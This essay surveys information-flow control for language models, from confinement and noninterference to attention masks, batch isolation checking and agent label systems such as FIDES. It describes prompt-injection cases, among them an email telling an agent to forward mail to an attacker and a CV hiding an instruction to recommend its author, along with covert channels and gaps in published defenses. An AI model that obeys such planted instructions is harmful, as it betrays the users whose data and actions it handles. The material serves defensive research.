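# Information-flow control for neural networks: checking what a model can route and hide

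## The ideas of information-flow control and the parts of a transformer

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that studies whether a secret input can influence what an observer sees. Access control restricts who may open a file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that it does not limit what a program does with the file after opening it, so the program may pass on the contents through error or malice. Information-flow control tracks the data through the whole computation, including whatever the program displays, sends or stores.

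Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about neural networks. A language model may receive a medical record, a stranger's web page and a user's question in a single prompt, and its answer may depend on any of them, possibly through unexpected parts of the network.

### Confinement

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program that somebody else owns. Even if the customer has blocked every unauthorised read and write, the service can still leak the data by transmitting it to the service's owner, and the customer will probably never find out. A service that computes wrong answers, by contrast, leaves those answers as evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

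In Lampson's cruder examples, the service stores the data until the service's owner next calls it, or writes the data to a file in the owner's directory. Other methods are subtler. The service can encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It can open and close a file in a pattern, while the owner's program keeps trying to open the same file and records when the system refuses. It can also vary how much work it does, so that another program on the same machine detects the slowdown. This channel is noisy, but Lampson observed that a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect on the machine is not exactly zero.

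A program is certainly confined if it keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. Lampson thought this rule impractical because it would also have to forbid requests to the operating system, since even innocent-looking ones can leak information. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubted that anyone could list the channels rigorously for even a moderately complex system of 1973.

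### Labels and implicit flows

A more systematic approach is to label every piece of data. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave each item a security class and defined which classes may flow into which others. A value computed from two items receives the join of their classes, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, a number computed from a medical and a financial record carries both labels and may move only into places cleared for both. Classes ordered in this way form a lattice. Because the ordering is transitive, a sequence of steps is secure if each step is, so a checker can work through a program one operation at a time. A label that records which inputs may have influenced a value is now called a taint label.

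The difficulty lies in spotting every flow. Here is a three-line program, adapted from Sabelfeld and Myers:

```
secret := secret mod 2
public := 0
if secret = 1 then public := 1
```

No line copies `secret` into `public`, but when the program ends, `public` holds the last bit of the original secret, just as if the program had contained the assignment `public := secret`. That assignment would be an explicit flow. The flow through the branch is implicit because the information travels through the choice of which instruction runs. When the secret is even, the assignment on the third line never executes, so a monitor that watches instructions as they run has nothing to flag, but anyone who finds a 0 in `public` has learned the bit. Denning stressed that the flow exists whether or not the conditional instruction runs.

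A run-time monitor can respond by treating everything after the branch as secret. Labels then only rise, and the results of ordinary computation soon carry labels too restrictive for their intended use, a problem known as label creep. The other response is to inspect both branches before running the program. Denning and Denning described such a check in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) and offered it as an answer to Lampson's problem. They designed it to fit into the analysis phase of an ordinary compiler. The method requires a program whose branches and variables the checker can interpret.

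### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a definition of what labels should guarantee. It models a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave the second group's output unchanged. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the idea with giving military multilevel security its formal basis.

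Programs and networks usually take inputs rather than streams of commands, so a closely related form has become more common. Split each input x into a public part and a secret part. Let f be the system and let obs pick out whatever the observer can see of its behaviour. Then f satisfies noninterference if

**for all inputs x and x′: if public(x) = public(x′), then obs(f(x)) = obs(f(x′)).**

A program satisfies noninterference if changing the secret part in any way, while the public part stays fixed, makes no difference to what the observer sees. The three-line program fails this test because secrets 4 and 5 leave different values in `public`. A program that reads `public` to update `secret` passes, as does one that computes extensively with the secret internally but shows the observer nothing that depends on it.

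The definition carries over to networks with little change. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, marks some input coordinates as public and the rest as secret, and requires the network to give the same output for any two inputs with the same public coordinates. Wurm also thinks exact equality is the wrong standard for a trained model. A network will fail this test if the secret correlated with anything in the training data, though usually by a margin far too small to matter.

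*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) treats training data, rather than the prompt, as the secret. It considers a company where each engineer may see only some code repositories. If two training sets differ only in data that a given engineer may not see, the models trained on them must give that engineer the same distribution over outputs.

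They compare distributions because language models usually pick their words at random, from probabilities that the network computes. Comparing only which outputs are possible would be too weak. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses among them. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't reveal the bit. But if the system chooses among the three options with equal probability, it prints the bit's true value two times in three, and an observer who can run it repeatedly will soon work out the bit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of programs that call a language model, therefore starts from equality of distributions. It then loosens the requirement for programs that may never finish, since whether a run ends can also depend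 on the secret.

### Two runs, one observer

Some security policies can be checked against a single log. For example, a run that reads a file and then writes to the network violates the policy "never write to the network after reading a file". A single log is not enough to check noninterference. A run in which the system answers "no" is harmless if the system would also have answered "no" with a different secret, but the log of that run does not contain the other answer. Clarkson and Schneider call such policies hyperproperties because they constrain the whole set of runs a system can produce rather than each run separately.

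In a deterministic system, any violation of noninterference can be found by comparing two runs, but not by examining one run alone. This suggests a method of checking called self-composition, which Clarkson and Schneider trace through earlier work. The method joins the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed, gives both halves the same public input and different secrets, and checks whether their public outputs can ever differ. This turns a question about pairs of runs into one about single runs of a bigger program, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

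One pair of runs with different outputs is enough to refute noninterference, but testing can't prove it for a language model, because a thousand pairs with identical outputs prove it only for those pairs and the model accepts more prompts than anyone could try. A transcript of one conversation can't prove or refute it on its own, however innocent or suspicious it looks, because noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs.

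The definition must also specify what the observer can see, because a system can leak to one observer and not to another. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which has to draw its power from a terminal that its owner may have no reason to trust. A program that is secure on an abstract computer can leak through the current it draws. A language model has several plausible observers: someone who reads the text, a customer whose interface also returns token probabilities, an auditor with access to the network's internal vectors, and someone who times the responses. Suppose that changing a secret lowers the probability of the most likely next word from 0.61 to 0.60. If the system always prints the most likely word, the reader of the text sees no change, but the customer with the probabilities does.

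The same methods that protect confidentiality, by keeping information from flowing to the wrong destinations, can also protect integrity, by keeping it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Integrity can be the more pressing concern for a model that reads web pages. In that case, a stranger's text takes the place of the secret input, and the goal is to protect the model's next action.

### Deliberate release and covert channels

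Strict noninterference rules out many useful programs. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and even a refusal reveals that the password is something else. A statistics office may want to publish the average of a set of confidential salaries. Declassification is the deliberate, specified release of such information. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort its many forms by what a system releases, who releases it, where and when. Formally, declassification weakens the two-run test. The observer must see no difference between two inputs that agree on both the public part and the released fact, so two payrolls with the same average must look alike, while payrolls with different averages may look different. An attacker can exploit a loose specification. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase,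 with no rule about which four. An attacker who asks for different digits each time eventually gets the whole number.

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed or authorised it to. Lampson introduced the term for effects such as the load a program places on the machine and distinguished these from leaks through stored data, but later usage covers both. In a storage channel, the sender changes some stored state, for example by opening or closing a file, and the receiver looks at it afterwards. In a timing channel, the sender changes when something happens, for example by making a reply slower. The two types can overlap. The position of a disk's arm is stored state, but another program infers it from how quickly the disk serves requests. For channels that are impractical to close, Lampson advised limiting how much information they can carry. The question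 then becomes how much information leaks, rather than whether any does. Leakage is the amount of information an observation reveals about the secret, usually measured in bits.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. For every position the network maintains a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector begins as an encoding of that one token, and each layer of the network then adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write out what a layer does to the vector x at position i in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

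```
y[i]     = x[i] + Attention(x[1], ..., x[i])
x_new[i] = y[i] + MLP(y[i])
```

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A hidden state is any internal vector that is not itself an output token.

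An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at position i with the keys at the positions it can attend to, and converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. A large weight means that a position contributes a large share of its value.

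In a standard transformer's forward pass (a single run from tokens to probabilities), attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. If a password at position 3 affects the answer at position 900 within one pass, the information travelled there through attention, perhaps in several hops over several layers. Information can also move between passes, because the token the software picks after one pass becomes part of the next input. A person can read that token but can't read a residual stream in the same way.

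The causal mask lets each position in these models attend only to itself and earlier positions. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) states this as the assumption that attention at position t depends only on inputs up to t. The mask gives every such network a limited form of noninterference. If the secret is the tokens after position t and the observer sees the hidden states up to t, changing the secret cannot change those states, whatever the weights are. The architecture does not protect earlier tokens from an observer at later positions. With full attention, a single layer is enough for each position to receive information from every position before it. Applying Denning's labels mechanically therefore marks everything after a secret token as secret from the first layer onwards, which is close to the most severe form of label creep.

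The mask also prevents later tokens from altering the keys and values of earlier positions, so the software can compute these once and store them in the KV cache. Above the first layer, the network computes each cache entry from a residual stream into which attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens, so the entry can carry information about those tokens as well as the one at its own position.

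DeLise and Cromelin tested how much of that material survives. They placed a secret code in a prompt, followed it with filler, and kept only the newest 512 positions in the cache, discarding the oldest entry as each new one arrived. They then asked for the code and scored the model's choice among four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Just after the code's own entries had left the cache, Mistral 7B chose correctly in 97% of trials, Muse Glimmer 30B in all of them, Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, in only 32%. As a control, they discarded the cache and recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of raw text. Once the code had left that window, accuracy averaged 24.4% across the five models.

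So the entries that remained in the cache carried the code, even though the code's own entries were gone. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, Mistral and Muse Glimmer were still at 89% and 96% when the code lay ten positions past the edge of the window, while both Qwen models had fallen to near chance. The architecture allows information to travel much further than ten positions. If each of L layers can attend over a window of W positions, the limit is L(W − 1) positions, which is 16,352 for 32 layers and a window of 512. DeLise and Cromelin call this a possible dependence, since only experiments can show whether a trained network uses the path.

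Attention sinks and register tokens look like natural places for information to collect. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although its content seems unimportant. It is very often the first token of the text, and DeLise and Cromelin cite earlier work in which discarding the cache entries of the first few tokens badly damaged a model's predictions. A register token is an extra token that designers add to the input to give the network a place to keep internal results. Researchers disagree about whether sinks and registers carry information about the rest of the input.

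### The question for a network

An analyst who applies the security terms to a network has to decide what they refer to. The secret is whatever must not influence the observed output, such as a passage in the prompt or a body of training data. The observer may see only the text, or may also see token probabilities, hidden states or response times. An unexpected position is any place in the computation that holds information about the secret even though the token there has no evident connection with it. Examples include the residual stream at a full stop fifty words after the secret, the cache entries that remained after DeLise and Cromelin's code was gone, a sink, and a register.

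A transformer can hold information without passing it on. The vector at that full stop might encode a password that no later step uses. Someone reading the text would then learn nothing from the vector, but someone reading the hidden states could learn the password. The question is whether noninterference, declassification and covert-channel analysis can determine, for a stated secret and a stated observer, if what the observer sees depends on information held in unexpected positions. Some researchers want to build isolation into the network. Others treat the model as opaque and put controls around it, test for dependence by intervening on inputs and hidden states, or measure how much information leaks.

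## The view that isolation must be built into the network

Training produces billions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what a network will do with a given prompt. Tests cover only the prompts that someone tries, and further training can invalidate the results. The architecture is easier to reason about because it determines which values each operation receives, it stays the same when the weights change, and a person or a program can inspect it. If no path leads from the secret to what the observer sees, the output does not depend on the secret for any prompt or any weights, including weights chosen by an attacker. On this view, designers should decide in advance which parts of a system may interact and remove every other connection.

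### From the causal mask to a general rule

The causal mask already keeps later tokens from changing earlier hidden states, and a short proof by induction over the layers shows why. Take two texts that agree up to position i and differ afterwards:

- Before the first layer, the residual stream at a position depends only on the token there and its position number. The two texts agree on both.
- Suppose the states at positions 1 to i agree after some layer. In the next layer, a position j no later than i compares its query with the keys at positions 1 to j. All of these come from states that agree, so the attention weights and the averaged values agree too. The MLP then works on position j alone, so the new states also agree.

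The argument holds whatever the model's weights are, but it requires the software to set the forbidden match scores to minus infinity before converting scores into attention weights. If the software instead computed attention weights over all positions and then deleted those for later positions, later tokens would still have an effect, because the conversion divides by a total that includes them.

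The same reasoning gives a general rule for other masks. A mask can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one position to another wherever the second can read the first. Suppose a password sits at position 3 and the answer begins at position 10. Deleting the arrow from 3 to 10 is not enough if position 7 can read position 3 and position 10 can read position 7, since the password can then reach position 10 in two layers. A mask isolates two positions only if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. When there is no chain, the proof sets aside the password's position and every position that a chain from it can reach. The remaining positions read only from each other, so the induction works for them as before. If there is a chain and the network has enough layers to follow it, the weights determine whether the password affects the answer.

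Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved a related result about the attention weights in a single run and checked it with the Lean 4 proof checker. If no route of attention leads from a piece of the prompt to a position, a very small change to that piece has no effect there, to first order. The result does not cover larger changes. Xu and colleagues construct an attention head that gives a piece of text a weight of about two billionths, but would give different text in the same place almost all the attention, which would flip the output. They compare this with an implicit flow through a branch that the program did not take. A fixed mask avoids the problem because it blocks the same connections whatever the text contains.

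The rule also assumes that attention is the only operation connecting positions. Some recent models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the text. Xu and colleagues show that a token in these models can make the summary fade faster, weakening what earlier tokens contributed, even if no later position reads the token itself.

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, applies the chain rule in what the paper calls a span veto. The server marks a span of the prompt and, at every layer, stops positions outside the span from reading positions inside it. Replacing the span's contents with other text of the same length therefore changes no state outside it. The length must stay fixed because the number of tokens is also information, although padding can hide it. The states match to the last bit only if the arithmetic is deterministic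 and does not vary with other requests on the same hardware.

Russinovich checked the implementation on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. Changing the span's contents left the states outside it bit-for-bit identical. When asked about eight facts that appeared only inside the span, the models recovered all eight without the veto and none with it. For models with recurrent layers, which also carry a running state, the implementation had to compute that state a second time as if the span were absent. The guarantee fails if the server reuses a KV cache from a request in which the span was visible, because the cached entries after the span may already contain information from it.

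### Users who share a batch

Servers often process a batch of several users' requests in a single pass to use the hardware more efficiently. These requests have no reason to interact, so enforcing strict noninterference between them doesn't make the model less useful. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes the Batch Isolation Checker, a program meant to prove from a model's graph of operations that each user's output depends only on that user's input.

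The checker applies Denning's idea of labels to tensors, the arrays of numbers that a network computes with. It works in three steps:

1. It gives each user in the batch a numbered label. Every tensor gets a shadow tensor of the same shape, whose entries record whose data may have influenced the matching numbers. Each user's input starts with that user's label, and the model's weights start with a neutral one.
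2. It goes through the graph and applies a label rule for each type of operator. A function of a single number copies the label, and an addition combines two labels. Each entry in a matrix product combines the labels of all the entries that feed into it. An operator that merely rearranges a tensor rearranges the shadow tensor in the same way.
3. It examines the labels on the outputs. If user 2's output carries only label 2, no other user's data can have influenced it.

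Storing a full set of labels for every number would take too much memory. The checker only needs to distinguish values that depend on no user, on one user or on several, so it stores the smallest and largest label, along with a set of flags. The rule for combining two entries is:

```
(flags1, min1, max1) * (flags2, min2, max2)
    = (flags1 ∪ flags2, min(min1, min2), max(max1, max2))
```

Data from user 2 has the pair (2, 2), and data from user 5 has (5, 5). Their sum has (2, 5), and the two numbers differ because the sum mixes users' data. Adding user 3's data would leave the pair unchanged, but the value fails the test either way. Later operations can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so a mixture can never pass as one user's data. The neutral pair is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any pair it is combined with unchanged. A flag marks random numbers because an operator that uses a random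 index might pick any entry, so its rule has to allow for all of them.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the Hugging Face website, all in ONNX, an open format that stores a model as a graph. The checker proved 361 isolated, found leaks in 269, and gave no verdict on the other 1,050. It could give a verdict only if a file was valid, used batching, had tensor sizes that the checker could fix in advance, and contained only operators for which the checker had a rule. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

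The leaks came from an operator that performs dynamic quantisation. Quantisation speeds up a model by rounding each of its numbers to one of 256 levels. The dynamic version spaces these levels according to the smallest and largest values in the tensor, and in the leaking models the tensor covered the whole batch. If one user's values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart and a value of 0.33 barely changes. If another user's request adds a value of 50 to the batch, the levels are 0.2 apart and the first user's 0.33 becomes 0.4. Küchler and colleagues think the leak may be hard to exploit, but it is still a covert channel of the noisy kind that Lampson warned about.

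Each of the 361 proofs holds only for the input sizes the checker used. A graph could behave differently for longer prompts, so the operator of a real service would have to check every size it allows. The proofs don't cover timing, so a user could still learn something about another request from a delay. They also rely on the compiler, the server and its cache handling working correctly.

### Trust levels inside one prompt

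Isolation is harder to impose within a prompt because the model is supposed to combine the parts. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, proposes a system called Contextual Integrity Verification to stop prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source takes control of a model. Every token gets a trust level according to where it came from. System instructions rank highest, followed by the user, tools, documents and web pages. A cryptographic tag ties each token to its level so that an attacker can't promote it. A mask then restricts attention according to these levels. Gupta's main theorem is that, for tokens p and q in an N-layer network,

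**if trust(p) < trust(q), then ∂H_q⁽ᴺ⁾ / ∂e_p = 0,**

where e_p is the initial vector for token p and H_q⁽ᴺ⁾ is the final hidden state at q. Changing a less trusted token therefore has no effect on a more trusted position. The proof is an application of the chain rule for masks. If no position may read anything less trusted than itself, no chain of reads can lead from low trust to high.

However, the mask Gupta prints works in the opposite direction. It stops a position from reading tokens that are *more* trusted than itself. This protects secrets in the system instructions from less trusted positions, but it lets a system message placed after a web page read that page, which the theorem rules out. An optional component of the system also assumes that low-trust positions can't see high-trust text, which suggests that the mask's direction isn't just a slip in the formula.

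Gupta wants to prevent untrusted text from influencing trusted positions and trusted secrets from reaching untrusted outputs. The theorem covers only the first protection. Enforcing both with a single ranking would prevent positions at different levels from reading each other, so the model could never apply the system's instructions to the user's question.

The label on the answer causes a further problem. Generated tokens inherit the lowest trust level in their history, so once a web page has entered the prompt, the answer has web-level trust. Even if the mask works as the theorem requires, the answer's tokens can then attend to everything, including an attacker's instructions on the page. The theorem doesn't protect the answer from those instructions, because the answer is no more trusted than the attacker. The answer's tokens can also attend to the system instructions, so the answer may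 reveal them. The system instructions usually come before the page, so the causal mask already keeps the page from affecting them. The trust mask adds protection for trusted text that comes after the page, and other software could use the label to avoid acting on the answer. Russinovich likewise objects that the system lets generated text attend to untrusted text.

Gupta tested a modified version of the language model Llama-3-8B on two sets of attack prompts, one of 100 and one of 246. Against the original model, 54% of the first set and 48% of the second succeeded, while none succeeded against the modified model. On ten kinds of harmless task, 93.1% of the modified model's output tokens matched the original's. The modified model took about 9.2 seconds to respond, compared with 4.4 for the original.

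These results don't confirm the theorem, since an attack can fail for many reasons and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer is protected. Gupta reports replacing 20 of the model's layers, but Llama-3-8B has 32. If the other 12 kept ordinary attention, information from untrusted text could pass through them, and the theorem would not apply to the model Gupta tested. A better check would be to change the untrusted text and compare the states at trusted positions bit for bit, as Russinovich did for the span veto.

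When Gupta replaced the hard mask with a strong penalty on forbidden attention, 1.2% of attacks succeeded. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) also uses a soft penalty, a four-by-four table of learned values that the model adds to its attention scores according to the sources of the two tokens. The design addresses both the direct route from untrusted text to the answer and the indirect route through permitted text. A learned penalty can make the flow very small, but it does not establish noninterference, because any finite score still produces some attention. The paper nonetheless presents the design as an architectural guarantee.

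*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no useful model could do better. If the positions that control a model's output attend to untrusted text at all, that text enters the computation behind the output. If they don't, the model can't use the text. The first half of this argument shows that the output is exposed to the text, but not that the text influences it, since Xu and colleagues prove that a head can give a token nearly all its attention and still pass on nothing from it. The second half is decisive for a web page that the user wants summarised, but weaker for text that the model ought to ignore. For example, Russinovich suggests using the veto to hide a protected attribute, such as race, from a model making a decision while leaving it visible to human readers, although other details in the file may still reveal it.

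### Keeping training data apart

The same approach can isolate training data if designers control which weights each body of data can change. The simplest safe rule, from *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), lets a company offer a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document used to fine-tune it. One restricted document can then bar most of the staff from using the model. Training a separate model for every combination of permissions would avoid this, but 50 bodies of data have 2⁵⁰ combinations.

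Tiwari and colleagues, who extended noninterference to training data, published an early solution in 2024. They start from a public model and train a separate small add-on module, called an expert, on each body of restricted data. For each request, the system picks a few relevant experts from those the user may access and combines their predictions. It chooses them by comparing the user's text with a summary vector for each permitted body of data. A component that learned this choice from all the data would leak, because its choice could depend on restricted material.

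Even so, one of their methods seems to violate noninterference. To save time when there are many experts, it first sorts all of them into groups, including those the user isn't allowed to access. Changing forbidden data could alter the groups, which could change the permitted experts the system picks. The slower method, which compares the text with every permitted expert, avoids this.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On posts from 50 Reddit communities, with every expert available, their design reduced perplexity by 38% compared with the public model. An ordinary model trained on all the data together reduced it by 48%. With access to just one community, the reduction was 11.5%. On code, the design reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, compared with about 75% for ordinary training. Responses took at most 1.9%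 longer, but only because three graphics processors ran three experts at the same time.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models with up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model and shares only the resulting weights. A version with four experts, one of them public, averaged 47.8 over 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. An unrestricted model trained on the same data scored 46.3 with equal computation and 51.5 with about twice as much.

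Removing an expert is meant to remove all influence of its data, but one optional step undermines this. Data owners use their private data to select similar public documents. To improve the router, which decides which experts handle each token, the developers then adjust the routing for all experts on the combined selection. Deleting one expert later does not undo the routing changes for the others. Skipping this step allows complete removal but lowers the score from 47.8 to 46.7.

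*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee that a module took no part in answering a request from a guarantee that training the module left the shared weights unchanged. GRAM provides only the first. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested this method on models with up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It trains removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity during a single training run, but restricted data also updates the shared weights some of the time, with probability 0.5 in the main experiments on 800-million-parameter models. Those models performed about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, both on the subjects they kept and on those they lost, with a fifth of the training compute. GRAM does not guarantee noninterference, because the restricted data has changed weights that every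 user's request passes through.

One of Roland and colleagues' experiments counts against requiring strict isolation. They removed the subject labels from half the training data, so a filtered model trained on unlabelled virology papers as general text. On subjects it was supposed to lack, it performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. GRAM only matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through. They think this happened because modules that had begun to specialise absorbed much of the unlabelled material. A structural proof takes the labels as given, so in practice a looser method can remove more when many labels are missing.

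### Labels that flag too much

The main objection to label tracking is that it flags every possible flow. In an ordinary prompt, label creep gives the answer every label, so an analyst learns only that the answer might depend on any part of the prompt.

Xu and colleagues measured how often such labels are unnecessary. They studied prompts from open-source programs, which insert pieces of text such as a question or a retrieved document into a template. Between 12% and 14% of these pieces had no visible effect on the output, so their labels were unnecessary. That rate is tolerable for a single request, but the unnecessary labels accumulate when an AI agent feeds each output into later requests. However, some of these labels may be correct under noninterference, because it also covers other contents a document could have had, and those might have changed the output.

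Defenders of label tracking reply that this is necessary for soundness, meaning that the method never misses a flow. Xu and colleagues' own tool, Sightline, learns from attention patterns which pieces of text the output uses. When they set it to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels. The 1% is an average over requests similar to those they used for calibration, and an attacker would look for the exceptions. Removing labels without missing any flows would require proving which inputs have no effect on the output given the trained weights, which takes far more computation than reading the graph.

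Structural isolation also can't express declassification, even with more precise labels, because a mask either blocks a connection or allows it. For example, a model that may reveal the average salary but not the individual salaries has to read them all to compute it. Once it can read them, the chain rule puts no limit on what else it reveals. To release only the average, designers need a narrower step outside the model, such as an ordinary program that computes the figure and passes on nothing else.

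## The view that the model should be treated as opaque

Some researchers want to put all of the protection in software outside the model. For example, a program that computes an average salary outside the model protects the individual salaries, however the model behaves. These researchers assume that any part of a model's input may influence any part of its output, so they have the software decide what may enter the model and which of its outputs may take effect. The assumption fits the full attention of a standard transformer. The approach also suits companies that rent a model and can't inspect its weights or change its attention mask, and the same rules keep working when the supplier replaces the model.

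### Labels around the model

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this view to agents. An agent consists of a language model and software that carries out the actions the model requests, known as tool calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to ignore the user and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

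Every message, tool result and argument carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If software combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both may read it. The emails then pass through the agent as follows:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public.
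2. The model asks for the emails. The software fetches them and labels them untrusted, with their senders and recipients as the permitted readers.
3. The software adds the emails to the conversation, which takes on their labels.
4. The model reads the conversation and produces a response. The software gives the response the label of the whole conversation, whatever it contains.
5. The response asks to send an email to the attacker, and the software checks it against two policies. A consequential action must depend only on trusted data, and everyone who receives a message must have permission to read the data behind it. The request fails both checks.

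The fourth step treats the model as opaque, so it can't miss a flow through the model, but it causes severe label creep. For example, the summary for the manager comes from the same untrusted conversation as the attacker's email, so the first policy blocks it too.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids much of this by hiding data from the main model. When a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can call a second model, which has no access to tools, to summarise the variable's contents, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The main model then calls a tool to send the manager a message with that variable as its text. Since the main model never received the emails, they could not affect its choice of tool or recipient. They can still affect the summary,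 and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make the second model return an empty one.

Sometimes the agent's next step depends on the hidden data, for example on whether an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can then force the second model to answer only true or false and record this restriction in the answer's label. A policy may let the main model act on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on untrusted text, since a single bit is too small to contain an attacker's instructions.

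FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires that, for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secret doesn't change what those calls write to places the observer can see. The secret may still affect which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract and one clause determines whether it calls a tool that takes no arguments and leaves a public trace. Anyone who sees the trace learns something about the clause. This is the same kind of implicit flow as in the three-line program. Costa and colleagues think full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid publicly visible tool calls after any call that may read secret data.

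They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks reduced the basic agent's completion rate from 75% to 37% on office tasks, from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking and from 93.3% to 20% on Slack. With the same checks, FIDES completed 59% of office tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. It did worse than the basic agent on travel, at 41% against 73%, because the checks let many travel tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES was 8 percentage points ahead, and 16 ahead with the stronger model o1.

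No attack succeeded, which shows that the checks work when the labels are right. This is little evidence of how well a company would label its own data, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. The version they tested also left out the true-or-false restriction, since few of the tasks needed it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's Agent Framework, so developers can now apply these labels to their own agents.

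Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that a tracker should also follow changes of meaning, influence on decisions, and data that returns through an agent's memory in a later session. Their tool detected flows substantially better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. It works offline, so it can audit what an agent has done but can't stop a harmful call.

### Labels for the inputs that mattered

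Many answers don't need every document in the prompt. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about New York's population, where a trusted page and an untrusted page both contain an answer. Their method looks for a less restrictive label in three steps:

1. It runs the model on all the documents and records the answer.
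2. For each less restrictive label, it removes the documents that the label excludes and measures how well the model predicts the recorded answer from the rest. The label is a candidate if perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance.
3. It picks a candidate, runs the model again on only the permitted documents, and returns the new answer with the new label.

The third step makes the method safe because the excluded documents are absent when the model writes the final answer. The second step is a heuristic that an attacker may be able to fool, but a mistake there can make the answer worse without letting those documents into its text.

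The label can still leak information, because the method chooses it after reading everything. Suppose a public article claims that a company will buy Firm A, and a secret memo either confirms this or names Firm B. An outsider who may see only public answers asks which firm it is. If the memo confirms the article, the recorded answer can be predicted well from the article alone, so the reply is labeled public and the outsider receives it. If the memo names Firm B, the answer can't be predicted well from the article, so the reply stays secret. The outsider can therefore tell whether the article was right by whether a reply arrives. With two labels, this reveals at most one bit per question.

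In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' tests, each question came with 14 documents with different labels, so there were 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 86% of 64 questions. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right set for 2% of questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13% with a 70-billion-parameter one. In a test on news articles, a better label was available for 647 questions, and the smaller model found it for 57% of them. In simulated agent conversations, the two models improved the label in 17 and 19 of the 20 cases that allowed it. The method may need many extra runs if there are many labels, and an attacker can add distracting text that prevents any improvement.

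Two papers try to avoid the extra runs by measuring influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input, and Štorek, Holzer and colleagues developed such a measure in *GIF* (2026). They imagine adding a little random noise to the vectors that encode a piece of the prompt, and bound how many bits the next token would reveal about that noise. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. Štorek and colleagues estimate that 82 bits flow from that instruction to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

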